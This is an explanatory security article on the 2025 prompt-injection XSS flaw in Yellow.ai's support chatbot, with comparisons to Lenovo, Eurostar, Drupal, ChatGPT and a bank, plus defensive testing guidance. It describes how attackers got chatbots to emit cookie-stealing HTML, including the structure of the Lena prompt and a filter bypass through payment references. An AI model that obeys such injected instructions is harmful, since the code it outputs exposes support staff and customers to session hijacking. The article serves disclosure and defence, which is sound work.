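# The 2025 cross-site scripting flaw in Yellow.ai's support chatbot

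## What Cybernews found and how the attack worked

In September 2025 the news outlet Cybernews reported a security flaw in the customer-service chatbot of Yellow.ai, a company that sells such chatbots to other businesses. Cybernews researchers had prompted the company's own chatbot to write HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, and a browser that displayed the answer would run the code. This put at risk the human support agents who take over when a customer wants to talk to a person. Code in the chat could copy the data that kept an agent logged in and send it to an attacker, who might then act as that agent. Yellow.ai fixed the flaw and later said that it affected only an experimental demo widget on its corporate website.

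Yellow.ai, formerly Yellow Messenger, dates from 2016 and has its headquarters in San Mateo, California. Its chatbots use large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to text. By August 2026, the company said it handled 16 billion conversations a year for more than 650 enterprise clients, and it was preparing to list on Nasdaq by merging with Bluerock Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company (Dina, 2026, *Yellow.ai’s SPAC plan*). The registration statement for the merger was publicly filed on 4 December (*Yellow.ai and Bluerock Acquisition Corp. Advance Proposed Business Combination*, 2026). On 17 September 2025, Willing (2025), in *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, noted that Sony, Hyundai, Domino's and Logitech all use the platform. A flaw in the shared platform would therefore matter far beyond Yellow.ai's own website,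 but the researchers said it was unclear whether the clients' chatbots had the same weakness.

Cybernews is a news outlet that also does its own security research. Its publisher launched it in 2019 and recruits for its newsroom in Vilnius, according to Mediatech's job advertisement *Artificial Intelligence Reporter (Cybernews)*. In CMS Critic's *Jurgita Lapienytė*, a profile of its editor-in-chief, Cybernews says its investigation team uses attackers' techniques to find vulnerabilities and discloses them. This account of the Yellow.ai attack relies on press reports that are all based on one Cybernews article, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm what it reported.

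### How a chat message can turn into code

Customers write to the chatbot through a chat widget, a chat window on a company's website. The model receives their text together with instructions from the company that runs the chatbot (the operator), such as which products to discuss. Both arrive as text, and nothing reliably separates the operator's instructions from those a customer types. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by writing text meant to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

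Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a much older problem that does not require a language model. It lets an attacker's code run in another person's browser as if it came from a trusted website. A browser builds a page from the HTML that a server sends, and any script in that HTML runs with the page's permissions. The script can read what the page shows, send requests in the user's name and often read the site's cookies. If a site inserts a stranger's text into the page as HTML, any script in that text gets the same permissions.

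The session cookie is the most useful cookie to an attacker. It is a small piece of data that a website uses to recognise a logged-in browser. The server issues it at login, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Anyone who copies it may be able to act as the logged-in user without knowing the password.

Support agents read and answer chats on a web page called an agent console. Yellow.ai's console is called Inbox. According to the company's documentation page *Use yellow.ai's inbox live chat*, an automated flow detects that the customer wants a person, asks for a name and a question, and raises a request. Inbox then assigns the chat to an available support agent, and it appears in that agent's list of chats. An attacker posing as a customer can therefore bring an employee into the conversation by asking for one. The attacker does not need a deceptive email or suspicious link,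 because opening the chat is the employee's job.

### From the prompt to the stolen session

Daily Security Review's *Security Flaw in Yellow.ai Chatbot Allowed Cookie Theft and Account Hijacking* gives the fullest account of the attack chain at Yellow.ai. The attack began with a few simple prompts that got the chatbot to answer in HTML. A filter on incoming messages could have stopped it at this stage by neutralising characters such as angle brackets or refusing overlong text. But this is probably the least dependable place for a check, because a request for HTML is ordinary English that can be phrased in many ways, and an attacker can describe the code in words and have the model write it.

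The model then produced the HTML. Cybernews's researchers attributed such behaviour to the "sycophantic helpfulness" of many LLMs, which is partly fair, but writing HTML on request is also a normal task for a model. The same answer would be harmless in a text file but dangerous in a page that an employee has open, and the model generally has no information about where its answer will appear. The useful check at this point is a separate program that inspects each answer and removes or rejects any code before passing it on.

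Next, the server saved the answer, including the code, in the conversation history, where it stayed until somebody loaded the conversation. Daily Security Review calls the chain self-sustaining from this point, which is accurate in the sense that the attacker needed no further help from the model. Sanitising the answer before storage, by removing dangerous HTML elements while keeping permitted formatting, would have left nothing harmful to load.

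When a support agent opened the chat, the saved answer became part of the page and the browser treated it as code. Output encoding at this step would have prevented that, whatever had gone wrong earlier. It converts characters such as angle brackets so that a browser shows them as text, and the agent would have seen only a message full of tags.

The browser ran the code and sent the session cookies to a server controlled by the attacker. Two browser-side protections can still prevent this theft after the code reaches the browser. The HttpOnly cookie setting stops scripts on the page from reading the cookie. A Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules a website sends to the browser about which scripts, images and connections it allows, can keep the code from running or block its request to the attacker's server.

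Finally, the attacker could use the copied cookie to take over the support agent's session in the customer support system. The server might have rejected the cookie if it had tied each session to one device. Without that check, the most a company can do is limit the damage by restricting what each account can access and monitoring sessions for unusual activity.

Cybernews itself named five weaknesses, which Willing quotes:

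- improper sanitisation of what users typed
- improper sanitisation of what the chatbot answered
- a web server that did not verify the chatbot's content
- the running of unverified code
- the loading of content from arbitrary places on the web

The list fits the attack chain well, but it is weak evidence about Yellow.ai in particular. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), published the month before, lists the same five points in nearly the same words for another company's chatbot. The points describe a class of flaw and do not establish which part of Yellow.ai's system failed, or how.

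### The better documented twin: Lenovo's Lena

The earlier report, on the computer maker Lenovo's customer-service chatbot Lena, supplies much of the detail missing from press accounts of Yellow.ai. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, dates the report to 18 August 2025. Lena used OpenAI's GPT-4, and Lenovo had built it on Microsoft Copilot Studio, as Willing reports, so it did not run on Yellow.ai's platform. The two cases are alike in how the model's text was handled after the model had written it.

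A single prompt of about 400 characters was enough to attack Lena. It began with a harmless question about a laptop's specifications, followed by a request for the answer as HTML, JSON (a format programs use to exchange data) and plain text, in the order Lenovo's server expected. The prompt specified that the HTML should include an image with a nonexistent address and an instruction for the browser to contact the attacker's server, with the cookies attached, when the image failed to load. It ended with a demand that the chatbot show the image, on the grounds that the customer's decision depended on it.

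Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, takes the case as a sign of how easy chatbots are to dupe, and persuading this one did take little more than asking firmly. The part about formats took more knowledge, since the researchers had to find out what Lenovo's server would accept. The code sat in an instruction attached to a broken image, so a filter that looked only for script elements would have missed it.

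The effects Cybernews describes, an image that fails to load and a request that carries cookies, happen in a browser. The web server stored the HTML and sent it out unchanged, though Cybernews writes at one point that the server executed the payload.

The press reports don't give the wording or length of the prompts used on Yellow.ai's chatbot. The four parts, the order of the formats and the broken image are documented only for the earlier Lenovo case. Although the outcome was similar, assuming that the Yellow.ai prompts shared these details would be a guess.

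Lena's code could run more than once. It ran when the attacker's browser displayed the answer, and sent that browser's cookies to a server. If the attacker then asked for a human, a support agent opened the same conversation, the image failed to load again, and the code sent the agent's cookies to the same server. SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk*, a short news brief, describes a similar two-stage sequence for Yellow.ai but doesn't explain the mechanism.

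Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken corrective action. Fisher found no evidence that criminals had reached customer data, and the OECD monitor classed the case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but no breach had been reported. The Lenovo report also raises the possibility of running system commands and installing backdoors on company machines. This is less certain than the cookie theft, because the researchers said they had attempted none of it, and a script in a web page normally has no access to the operating system, so an attacker would need another flaw.

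### Reflected or stored

Cybernews called the Yellow.ai flaw a reflected XSS vulnerability. In this type of attack, the site returns the attacker's code directly in its response to a request, whereas in stored XSS it saves the code, which runs when someone later opens the page.

Official records of flaws in two other chat products show what "reflected" and "stored" XSS usually mean. NIST's *CVE-2024-30264 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes reflected XSS in the sign-in page of Typebot, an open-source chatbot builder. The attacker crafts a link containing code, which runs only if a user clicks the link. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes stored XSS in Tawk Live Chat. An attacker uploads a PDF containing code through the chatbot, the application stores the file, and the code runs when other users open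 it.

By that standard, the reported attack on Yellow.ai was stored XSS. The chatbot's answer went into the conversation history, and the code ran later in the browser of someone who had not written the prompt. Cybernews's label, "reflected", fits the attacker's side of the conversation, because the same answer also returned the code directly to the attacker's chat widget.

Who can be harmed depends on whether the malicious code is reflected or stored. Code that runs only in the attacker's own chat widget steals only the attacker's own cookies. To harm anyone else, the attacker would have to get a victim to send the malicious prompt, perhaps through a prepared link. Stored code doesn't require this, and in a support system it reaches an employee whose account may open many customers' conversations. A company that relied on the label "reflected" might test its chat widget carefully and never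 check the agent console, where the reported theft took place.

A case at the rail operator Eurostar shows why injected HTML is much more serious if it can reach another person's chat. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, researchers found that they could make Eurostar's chatbot display malicious code or fake links in the user's own chat window. They also found that the system did not verify conversation and message identifiers, which may have allowed an attacker to place such content in somebody else's conversation.

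The attacker also does not have to take part in the chat. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a September 2026 security advisory for a chatbot module in that website software, describes a related XSS flaw, found a year after the one at Yellow.ai, that an attacker can exploit by planting a prompt injection in a site's editorial content. Code that appears only in a user's own chat may therefore result from text that someone else planted on the website.

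### When a stolen cookie is worth having

An attacker who runs code in a support agent's browser can steal the agent's session only if scripts can read the session cookie. If the cookie is marked HttpOnly, the browser still sends it to the site with each request, so the agent notices no difference, but scripts cannot read it.

The cookie must also apply to the address of the page where the code runs, because browsers let a script read only those cookies. Code in a chat widget on a corporate website therefore cannot read the cookies of an agent console on an unrelated domain; it has to run in the console. Even there, it may be unable to read the session cookie if the console shows the conversation in a frame from a separate address and the cookie applies only to the main page.

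The stolen cookie must also open a useful session. Websites set cookies for language preferences, visitor statistics and the state of a chat, and a script that sends off every cookie it can read may collect only these. A session cookie stops working once the server ends the session, and until then it gives the attacker only the access that the employee's account has.

The published details about Yellow.ai don't demonstrate an account takeover, although the attack chain makes the claim of hijacking plausible. The researchers' statement, as Willing quotes it, refers to session cookies for the support agent's account. Her own summary refers to cookies that Yellow.ai's chatbot created, which would not necessarily log anyone in to Inbox. None of the press reports names the cookie, gives its settings or mentions that the researchers logged in with a stolen copy. Cybernews is more explicit about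 Lenovo. It states that someone with the stolen cookie could log in to the support system without an email address, username or password, and potentially see active chats and perhaps past ones.

Even where these conditions for stealing the cookie are not met, a script in the agent console can act inside the employee's session while the page is open, because the browser attaches the cookie to the script's requests whether or not the script can read it. Cybernews lists other uses of the same kind of flaw at Lenovo, including changing what support agents see, recording their keystrokes and sending them to a fake login page.

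Some applications keep login data in localStorage, a browser store that scripts on the same site can read, instead of in cookies. HttpOnly does not cover localStorage, so an injected script could steal a login token there even if the developers had set their cookies carefully. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24399*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency team, describes a flaw in ChatterMate, a chatbot framework that ran HTML and JavaScript entered by a user as chat input. The code could reach both cookies and tokens in localStorage.

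## Yellow.ai's fix and response

According to Daily Security Review, Yellow.ai closed the flaw by sanitising any code the chatbot produces and displaying it as plain text. Willing also reports that the company sanitised the generated code so that it would not run. Neither source gives the date of the fix or of Cybernews's report to the company, so it is unclear how long the flaw stayed open.

### What the fix changed

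A customer who asks the chatbot for HTML may still get it, but the browser now shows the markup as text, so no script runs and nothing sends a cookie to the attacker.

Cybernews noted that the chatbot can still give instructions for writing harmful code, and Daily Security Review concludes that the risk is lower but not gone. The remaining risk is different, because somebody now has to copy the text and run it for it to do harm, whereas in the reported attack the support agent only had to open a chat. A person who wants malicious JavaScript also has easier ways to get it than a customer-service chatbot. Another advantage of the fix is that it does not depend on the model refusing requests.

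The press accounts do not specify where in the system Yellow.ai made the change. If Yellow.ai converts the text each time a page displays a message, the fix also covers answers already saved on the server. If it only cleans new answers before saving them, the old ones remain dangerous for as long as someone can open them. *Chat widget FAQs*, part of Yellow.ai's product documentation, states that conversation history remains accessible for 30 days, but does not specify whether Inbox, the company's agent console, keeps conversations longer.

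The location of the fix also matters because the same message can appear in several places. *Release History*, Yellow.ai's log of product changes, describes a tool that masks sensitive messages in Inbox, chat transcripts and exported conversations. A fix that worked only in the chat widget would leave those other views unchanged. The reported theft took place in a support agent's browser, so the fix had to cover the agent console, but neither press account confirms that it did.

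### The demo-widget statement

Cybernews disclosed the flaw to Yellow.ai privately. Willing writes that the company did not acknowledge the disclosure. Daily Security Review reports only that there was no public acknowledgement, so the company may have replied privately. Yellow.ai then fixed the flaw. Cybernews asked whether the chatbots of Yellow.ai's clients had the same weakness, but had not received an answer when Daily Security Review published its account.

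Yellow.ai later gave an explanation to CX Today, the trade publication that had run Willing's article on 17 September 2025, which added it as a note at the top of the article. The company said the attack was on an experimental demo widget on its corporate website, not on a production system, and that its production environment has "different security configurations".

Yellow.ai's note contradicts less of the Cybernews report than it may seem to. The researchers described an attack on Yellow.ai's own chatbot and said they did not know whether clients were exposed. Yellow.ai accepts that the attack took place and offers the reassurance that clients' systems are configured differently, but a different configuration is not necessarily safe. The company does not claim in the note that production systems displayed HTML as text, that the demo had no connection to them, or that no employee's cookie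 was at risk.

The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on whether there was a support agent to attack. Cybernews said an attacker could steal a support agent's session cookies and get into the customer support platform. If visitors to the demo talked only to a model, there was no agent whose cookies could be stolen. Either the demo passed chats on to employees, or Cybernews inferred that part of the attack from how such systems usually work, perhaps with its recent Lenovo findings in mind. SC Media describes the theft only as something attackers could do.

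Yellow.ai's documentation partly supports its statement. *Chat widget FAQs* says that the widget does not support HTML tags. To prevent web attacks, the widget blocks them and converts any content that contains them into plain text. A copy of the page from 21 November 2024 already has this wording, so Yellow.ai did not write it in response to Cybernews. The demo therefore did not behave as the company had documented for the standard product.

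The demo may have been a separate, less careful build, or the documented protection may sometimes have failed in both the demo and the product. Only a test of a client's widget from before the fix could show which explanation is right, and nobody has published one.

The documentation appears to be inexact. In *Fonts and HTML tags*, an undated thread on Yellow.ai's user forum, Mohammed asked which tags the platform supported. Someone, apparently on the company's staff, replied that the web widget supported three: bold, italic and links. *Chat widget FAQs* itself includes sample code for a widget banner with bold tags in its text. A widget that accepts some HTML has to interpret it and filter out the rest, which is harder to get right than turning everything into text. A link, for example, can carry a script in its address that runs when someone clicks it. The forum reply and the sample code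 may reflect an older version of the widget, and both concern text that the operator writes, not the model. Still, they are a reason not to take one FAQ answer as proof of how the widget behaved in 2025.

The answer also covers only the chat widget. Even if the widget displayed every tag as text, the agent console could render the same saved message as HTML, and an attack would then succeed in the employee's window.

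Yellow.ai has not explained what the "different security configurations" are. One possibility is a content security policy (CSP). *Content Security Policy*, the company's instructions for clients, warns them never to allow inline scripts (code written directly into the page), which is sound advice against this kind of attack. But its server configuration examples use the policy's report-only form, which makes the browser report violations without blocking them. Even an enforced policy would protect only the client's website, where the widget sits, and not a separate agent console.

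### What would settle the question of scope

The most important missing fact is whether the demo shared an agent console with production. If its chats arrived in the Inbox where employees answered real customers, the code would have run on a production page, and the widget's experimental status would hardly matter. According to *Use yellow.ai's inbox live chat*, the operator must set up the handover to a person and give employees access to Inbox, so the company should know whether anyone had done this for the demo.

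Shared cookies are another possible link between the corporate website and the platform. Clients log in to the platform at cloud.yellow.ai, which Yellow.ai's *Domain whitelisting* gives as an example of a subdomain of yellow.ai, the corporate website's domain. A script on the corporate website could have read the platform's login cookie in the browser of anyone logged in if the cookie was valid for yellow.ai and all its subdomains and lacked HttpOnly, but not if it was limited to cloud.yellow.ai. The press reports do not mention which setting Yellow.ai used.

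The demo may also have shared code with the product. According to *Content Security Policy*, the standard widget connects to cloud.yellow.ai and fetches its files from a Yellow.ai server. The installation code in *Chat widget FAQs* loads the widget's main file from a folder called "latest", which suggests that clients generally run the same current version. A flaw in that file, or a fix to it, could therefore reach all of them at once. If the demo loaded the same file, production widgets probably had the flaw too, unless some setting protected them. If the demo was a separate build, the flaw may have been limited to it.

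It remains unclear whether Cybernews captured a real support agent's cookie. Cybernews could settle this with a record of a request from an employee's browser that includes the cookie's name, which would show that the demo reached a console that people used. If the researchers received only cookies from their own browsers, they showed that the code ran but not that it could reach anyone else.

Later coverage has also dropped the "demo" label. In December 2025, *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) described the Yellow.ai flaw as one that could have enabled account hijacking before the company patched it, and did not mention that Yellow.ai had disputed its scope.

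### Public records and the audit report

As of December 2026, there is no known report that criminals exploited the flaw, no company advisory about it and no CVE number (the identifier security databases use for a publicly known vulnerability). The missing CVE number means little, because providers often repair hosted services without requesting one when customers have nothing to install. The lack of reported exploitation is mildly reassuring, but a stolen cookie leaves few traces that a victim would notice, and the server logs that might show misuse belong to Yellow.ai.

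A December 2025 copy of *Release History* lists security improvements such as message masking and encrypted collection of card details, but not this repair. The two updates visible in October 2026 on the *Yellow AI Trust Center*, where the company publishes security information for customers, were both about compliance. They covered a renewed certification for handling payment data and a new SOC 2 Type II report.

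SOC 2 is a standard for outside audits of a service company's controls, and a Type II report covers how those controls worked over a period. Yellow.ai's report covers security, availability and confidentiality from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, which includes the month when Cybernews published its findings.

The audit is relevant to whether the company manages security in an orderly way, for example in how it approves changes and grants access, but it does not settle whether one widget was safe. Such auditors generally test samples of a company's procedures and do not try to inject code into every page. The audit may also have left out an experimental demo on a marketing website. Yellow.ai releases the full report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public cannot check which systems it covers or whether the auditor noted any exceptions.

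### The disclosure policy

Yellow.ai invites outside researchers to report flaws under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP) Policy*. These terms are from July 2026 and may not have applied when Cybernews contacted the company in 2025.

Only cloud.yellow.ai is in scope under the policy, although Yellow.ai encourages reports of critical flaws elsewhere and considers them case by case. A flaw in a demo on the corporate website would therefore not be guaranteed to qualify for the programme. A researcher could argue that the widget is in scope because it communicates with cloud.yellow.ai, a situation the policy does not address.

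Yellow.ai also generally excludes three kinds of finding that bear on this attack: cookies without the HttpOnly setting, departures from best practice in a CSP, and self-XSS, where injected code affects only the user who entered it. Such exclusions are common and defensible, since a missing cookie setting does no harm unless an attacker can also run a script, and automated scanners can produce such findings in large numbers.

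In a chatbot, however, self-XSS and a missing HttpOnly flag can combine into a serious attack. A researcher who sees code run in their own chat window has found self-XSS, which the policy excludes. But the same code can steal a support agent's session cookie if the agent opens the chat and the cookie lacks the HttpOnly flag. The researcher may be unable to demonstrate that theft without involving a real employee, and the policy prohibits researchers from accessing data that isn't theirs. A reviewer who sorted reports strictly by category could therefore dismiss each part of the attack without considering the whole.

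In the policy, Yellow.ai promises to acknowledge reports within three to five business days, with no stated exception for out-of-scope reports. If the policy applied in 2025 and Willing is right that Yellow.ai never acknowledged the disclosure, the company broke that promise, but neither condition is certain. The press reports do not mention which channel Cybernews used.

### How Lenovo and Eurostar responded

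Lenovo handled a similar report more openly. In a statement quoted by Cybernews, the company confirmed that its chatbot had an XSS vulnerability, said it had assessed the risk and taken corrective action, and thanked the researchers for responsible disclosure. It gave no technical details of the fix, so outsiders couldn't judge it any better than they could judge Yellow.ai's.

Eurostar responded much worse to reports of flaws in its chatbot. The security firm Pen Test Partners reported several flaws to the rail operator on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June, but got no answer to either message, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Hackread reports that the researchers reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July, and that he told them to use the disclosure programme they had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme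 and said it had no record of the report.

During these exchanges, Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) gives a somewhat milder account, in which a security executive suggested that their repeated attempts to draw attention to the flaws could be seen as blackmail. Pen Test Partners replied that it had made no threat. Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email.

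Like Yellow.ai, Eurostar called its chatbot experimental. It also told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Yellow.ai has not said publicly what its demo could access.

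## How to handle chatbot output as untrusted data

Anyone who can influence a chatbot's prompt can influence its answer, so a company should trust the answer no more than the customer's own text. A stranger can ask the chatbot to write HTML, so the company should restrict the chatbot's HTML in its agent console as strictly as it would a stranger's. Honest customers can also trigger the problem, because the model may draw on web pages, uploaded files or help articles that somebody else wrote.

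OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose free guidance many auditors and buyers treat as a baseline. Its guidance on this mistake, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, advises developers to "treat the model as any other user", encode each answer for the place where it will appear, set a strict CSP and log answers to spot unusual patterns.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of LLM risks on 3 August 2026. Improper output handling moved from LLM05 to LLM10, and LLM05 now refers to data and model poisoning, so an audit questionnaire should name the edition as well as the number. The lower ranking is a poor reason to take the risk less seriously. Community votes made up three-quarters of the ranking and a set of recorded incidents the rest, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security-testing company Invicti. Invicti attributes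 the drop to other risks becoming more urgent. The entry has also expanded to cover programs that automatically fetch images or other outside resources mentioned in an answer.

### List every place where answers appear

The list should include the chat widget, the agent console, emailed transcripts, tickets and exported conversations. It should also include message previews, phone notifications, search results and supervisors' dashboards, which are easier to forget. For each place, it helps to record who opens it, which program displays the text and what the viewer's account can do. Some of these programs may belong to another vendor, as when a chatbot passes conversations to a separate ticket system.

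Drupal's AI module shows why one fix may not be enough. In December 2025, Drupal (2025) disclosed that the module did not sufficiently filter model responses, which allowed XSS through prompt injections in user-written content (CVE-2025-13981). In June 2026, Drupal fixed another XSS flaw in previews of model-generated HTML or Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text). A third fix followed in September for structured results in certain older configurations. Drupal rated this flaw moderately critical and knew of no public code for exploiting it. The advisories don't make clear whether the first fix missed these displays or developers added them later, but in either case a company needs an up-to-date list of the places where it displays model output.

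A flaw in a separate Drupal module more closely resembles the agent-console problem. The module sent a page's content, including readers' comments, to a model for analysis and saved the resulting report for privileged users. Drupal (2026) found that the report bypassed the site's normal HTML filter. Someone who could plant text in a comment might therefore run code in the browser of an employee with far greater access.

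### Choose a format for each place

Plain text with output encoding is the safest choice for most support chats. Developers usually get the encoding by inserting the answer into the page as text rather than as HTML. Bold type disappears and links are no longer clickable, but the display program can restore links by recognising ordinary web addresses and building the links itself, so that the model never supplies HTML.

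The right encoding depends on where the output will be used. Converting angle brackets protects a web page but not a spreadsheet, where a cell that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula. In email, a convincing fake link is often the greater danger, since many mail programs block scripts.

An allowlist sanitiser keeps the tags on a fixed list and removes the rest. It suits a chat widget that needs lists, links or bold type. AWS's *Server-side sanitization and using custom tags and attributes in responses* describes one in QnABot, a chatbot that companies can run on Amazon's cloud. To permit an extra tag, a company must edit two copies of the list in the source code, then rebuild and redeploy the chatbot. The inconvenience may be useful, because AWS warns that an unsafe addition could bring XSS back. Voiceflow, which sells tools for building chatbots, makes it much easier to permit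 dangerous tags. Its widget blocks script and frame tags by default, but Voiceflow's *Allowing dangerous HTML elements* explains that a client can permit them with one setting.

Both products allow images by default. An image can leak information without any script because the browser requests it from whatever address the tag contains. An attacker may get the model to put details of the conversation into that address. A company that doesn't need images in answers should leave them off the allowlist, or at least load them only from its own server.

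A sanitiser can also miss code inside permitted content. Cognigy, another vendor of customer-service chatbots, used a sanitiser called DOMPurify in its chat components. According to Aikido's *@cognigy/chat-components is vulnerable to Cross-site Scripting (XSS)* (2026), DOMPurify cleaned the outer HTML but treated a page nested inside a frame as an ordinary string, so an attacker could hide a script in the nested page. Cognigy's fix sanitises the nested content as well and repeats the process until the result stops changing. A chat that doesn't need embedded pages can avoid this problem by not allowing frames.

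Sanitisers need updates like any other software. IBM told users of its AI chat components to install a new version because a flaw in the DOMPurify sanitiser meant it might not clean HTML properly if other code had already tampered with the page.

The third format, an isolated frame, displays the answer as a small separate page at a different web address, with restrictions that the browser enforces. Developers might consider it when a chatbot must show interactive content. It takes more work than the other two formats because developers have to maintain the second address and control every message that passes between the frame and the main page.

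A flaw in ChatGPT shows why those messages matter. ChatGPT can display HTML from a chat in an isolated frame. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter found that the frame's isolation worked, but a mathematics library in the main page accepted messages containing raw HTML from any sender. A malicious shared chat could use this to run code in the signed-in session of a person who opened it, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Unlike Yellow.ai's chatbot, ChatGPT isolated the HTML from the chat, but its main page trusted what came out of the frame. OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after the report, and the page now rejects those messages.

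### Protect the text where a program displays it

The protection belongs in the program that displays the answer, because its developers know whether the text is going into a web page, an email or a spreadsheet. If a server encodes text for a web page before saving it, an export may contain codes in place of ordinary symbols the customer typed.

Cybernews recommends sanitising content before storage as well. This is a reasonable extra layer, but it cannot replace protection at display because a later program may turn harmless-looking text into HTML. Markdown is the usual example, so a widget that converts it should sanitise the HTML after conversion, when all the tags exist.

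Filtering prompts, or telling the model never to write HTML, is much weaker than output encoding. Encoding works because a browser follows fixed rules for separating markup from text, but a model has no such rules for separating instructions from other text, as Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing software, points out. OWASP therefore advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

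Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a filter that failed in this way. Researchers at the security firm asked their own business bank's chatbot to add a payee whose name contained an image tag, and the chatbot displayed the tag as HTML. When they attached code to the image by a well-known method, something blocked the request, but a less common method worked. They had code running within two minutes of first using the chatbot.

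The researchers then looked for a way to reach another customer. The payment system did not accept angle brackets in payment references, which should have ruled out HTML. They sent one-cent transfers with references that described the tag in permitted characters, and the chatbot reassembled it when a user asked about transactions. Cybernews's advice to accept only approved characters would not have stopped this, because the references contained only approved characters. In the recorded demonstration, the user's question repeated some of the instructions, so it did not quite show that an innocent question would be enough. The researchers also delivered the code through white text in a PDF invoice, which the chatbot read after the user uploaded it.

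The bank first classified the flaw as one that could affect only the user's own session. Yellow.ai's exclusion of self-XSS encourages the same misjudgement. But the bank's system had automatically forwarded one test conversation to a human support agent, and Positive Security did not test whether the HTML also ran on the agent's screen. Two days after the report, the bank said it had fixed the problem. In a quick retest, the chatbot's answers always seemed to be encoded.

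Prompt filters can still reduce the number of attacks and alert a company to attempts. The display should be safe even when they fail.

### Limit the damage if the display fails

A content security policy (CSP) should cover the agent console as well as the page with the chat widget. It should forbid inline scripts and limit scripts, images and connections to as few outside addresses as possible. The bank had no CSP, so the injected code could load a larger script from the researchers' server and send data back. ChatGPT's CSP blocked inline code but allowed scripts from YouTube, and the researchers used one of those. Blocking YouTube would have stopped that version of the attack but left the flaw in the main page.

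The server examples in Yellow.ai's *Content Security Policy* include a report-only form, which helps a company find out which legitimate features a policy would break. The company then has to switch to the enforced form to get any protection.

The agent console's session cookie should be HttpOnly so that scripts cannot copy it, but an injected script can still act inside the open session. Two demonstrations did this without needing a stolen cookie. In the bank case, the injected code fetched the user's email address from the bank's own systems. The ChatGPT researchers' code listed recent conversations and read part of a private one.

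Sensitive actions therefore need a check that a script can't complete alone, such as a code from the employee's phone before a bulk export or password change. Narrow permissions also help. If a support agent's account can open only the chats assigned to it, a script running in that account can't download the whole customer database. The chatbot's account should have equally limited access.

Hosting the public widget and any demos on a separate domain keeps code there from reaching the console's cookies. This doesn't help if the console renders the chatbot's answers as HTML, so the console still needs to encode them before displaying them.

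### Test with a harmless marker

A company can check its displays without attack code by using HTML's `mark` tag, which only highlights text. A display meant to show plain text should show `<mark>test</mark>` exactly as written. If "test" appears highlighted and without the tags, the browser has treated the text as HTML.

Suppose a company wants to check the chat widget, the agent console, the emailed transcript and the ticket. The marker can reach each of these four places by three routes: a customer can type it, the model can write it on request, or the chatbot can retrieve it from a document. That makes twelve checks. If the tester puts a different word inside the tag for each route, such as "typed", "model" and "document", they can see where each marker came from.

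The tester uses test accounts for both the customer and the support agent, so no real customer or employee is involved. The tester first types the marker into the chat, then asks the chatbot to repeat a marked word exactly. For the third route, the tester adds a marked word to a test help article and asks a question that should make the chatbot quote it. The tester then asks for a human, opens the conversation in the console, creates a ticket and sends the transcript.

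In this invented example, the company has chosen plain text everywhere except the emailed transcript, where a sanitiser allows bold type and links but not highlighting.

| Route of the marker | Chat widget | Agent console | Emailed transcript | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by a customer | Pass: tags visible | Pass: tags visible | Pass: plain word | Pass: tags visible |
| Written by the model | Pass: tags visible | **Fail: word highlighted** | Pass: plain word | Pass: tags visible |
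| Retrieved from a document | Pass: tags visible | **Fail: word highlighted** | Pass: plain word | Pass: tags visible |

The two failures suggest that the console encodes customers' messages but not the chatbot's answers. A tester who only typed the marker as a customer, or only looked at the widget, would have missed this. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* similarly has separate tests for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection (through material such as a document) and unsafe outputs.

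A check counts only if the marker reached the display. Models sometimes drop a tag, paraphrase the document or encode the brackets. Positive Security found that the bank's chatbot encoded some answers and not others, especially when the requested HTML was complicated, so a single clean result proves little. The tester should confirm that the tag is in the saved message, and record the check as untested if it isn't. Replacing the model's answer with a fixed one in a test system gives more reliable results, because the display then receives the same text every time.

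A highlighted word is a failure in a place that should show plain text, but it does not prove that a script would run, since a sanitiser might permit that one tag and remove dangerous ones. The sanitiser may also be flawed even if the word appears plain in the transcript. This test would have missed the Cognigy flaw, because the dangerous code was in a nested page. Wherever a company relies on a sanitiser or an isolated frame, a security tester should also try nested content, unusual attributes and links in a test environment.

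The twelve checks are simple enough to automate and run before each release. The company should repeat them after any change to the widget, the console, the sanitiser or its allowlist, and add three more whenever answers start to appear in a new place. Changing the model is also a reason to repeat them, although a display that passes with fixed answers should be safe with any model.

### Questions for a vendor

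A company that buys a chatbot usually can't inspect the agent console's code, so it has to ask. These questions cover the main risks:

- Where do the chatbot's answers appear, and is each place plain text, sanitised HTML or an isolated frame?
- Do the model's answers get the same treatment as text that customers type?
- Which sanitiser do you use, how quickly do you install its updates, and which settings can weaken it?
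- Does the agent console have an enforced CSP, and which outside addresses does it allow?
- Is the console's session cookie HttpOnly, which domains does it cover, and which actions require a further check?
- When did you last test these displays, on which version, and may we see the results?
- Would your disclosure programme accept a report from a researcher who has run code only in their own chat window?
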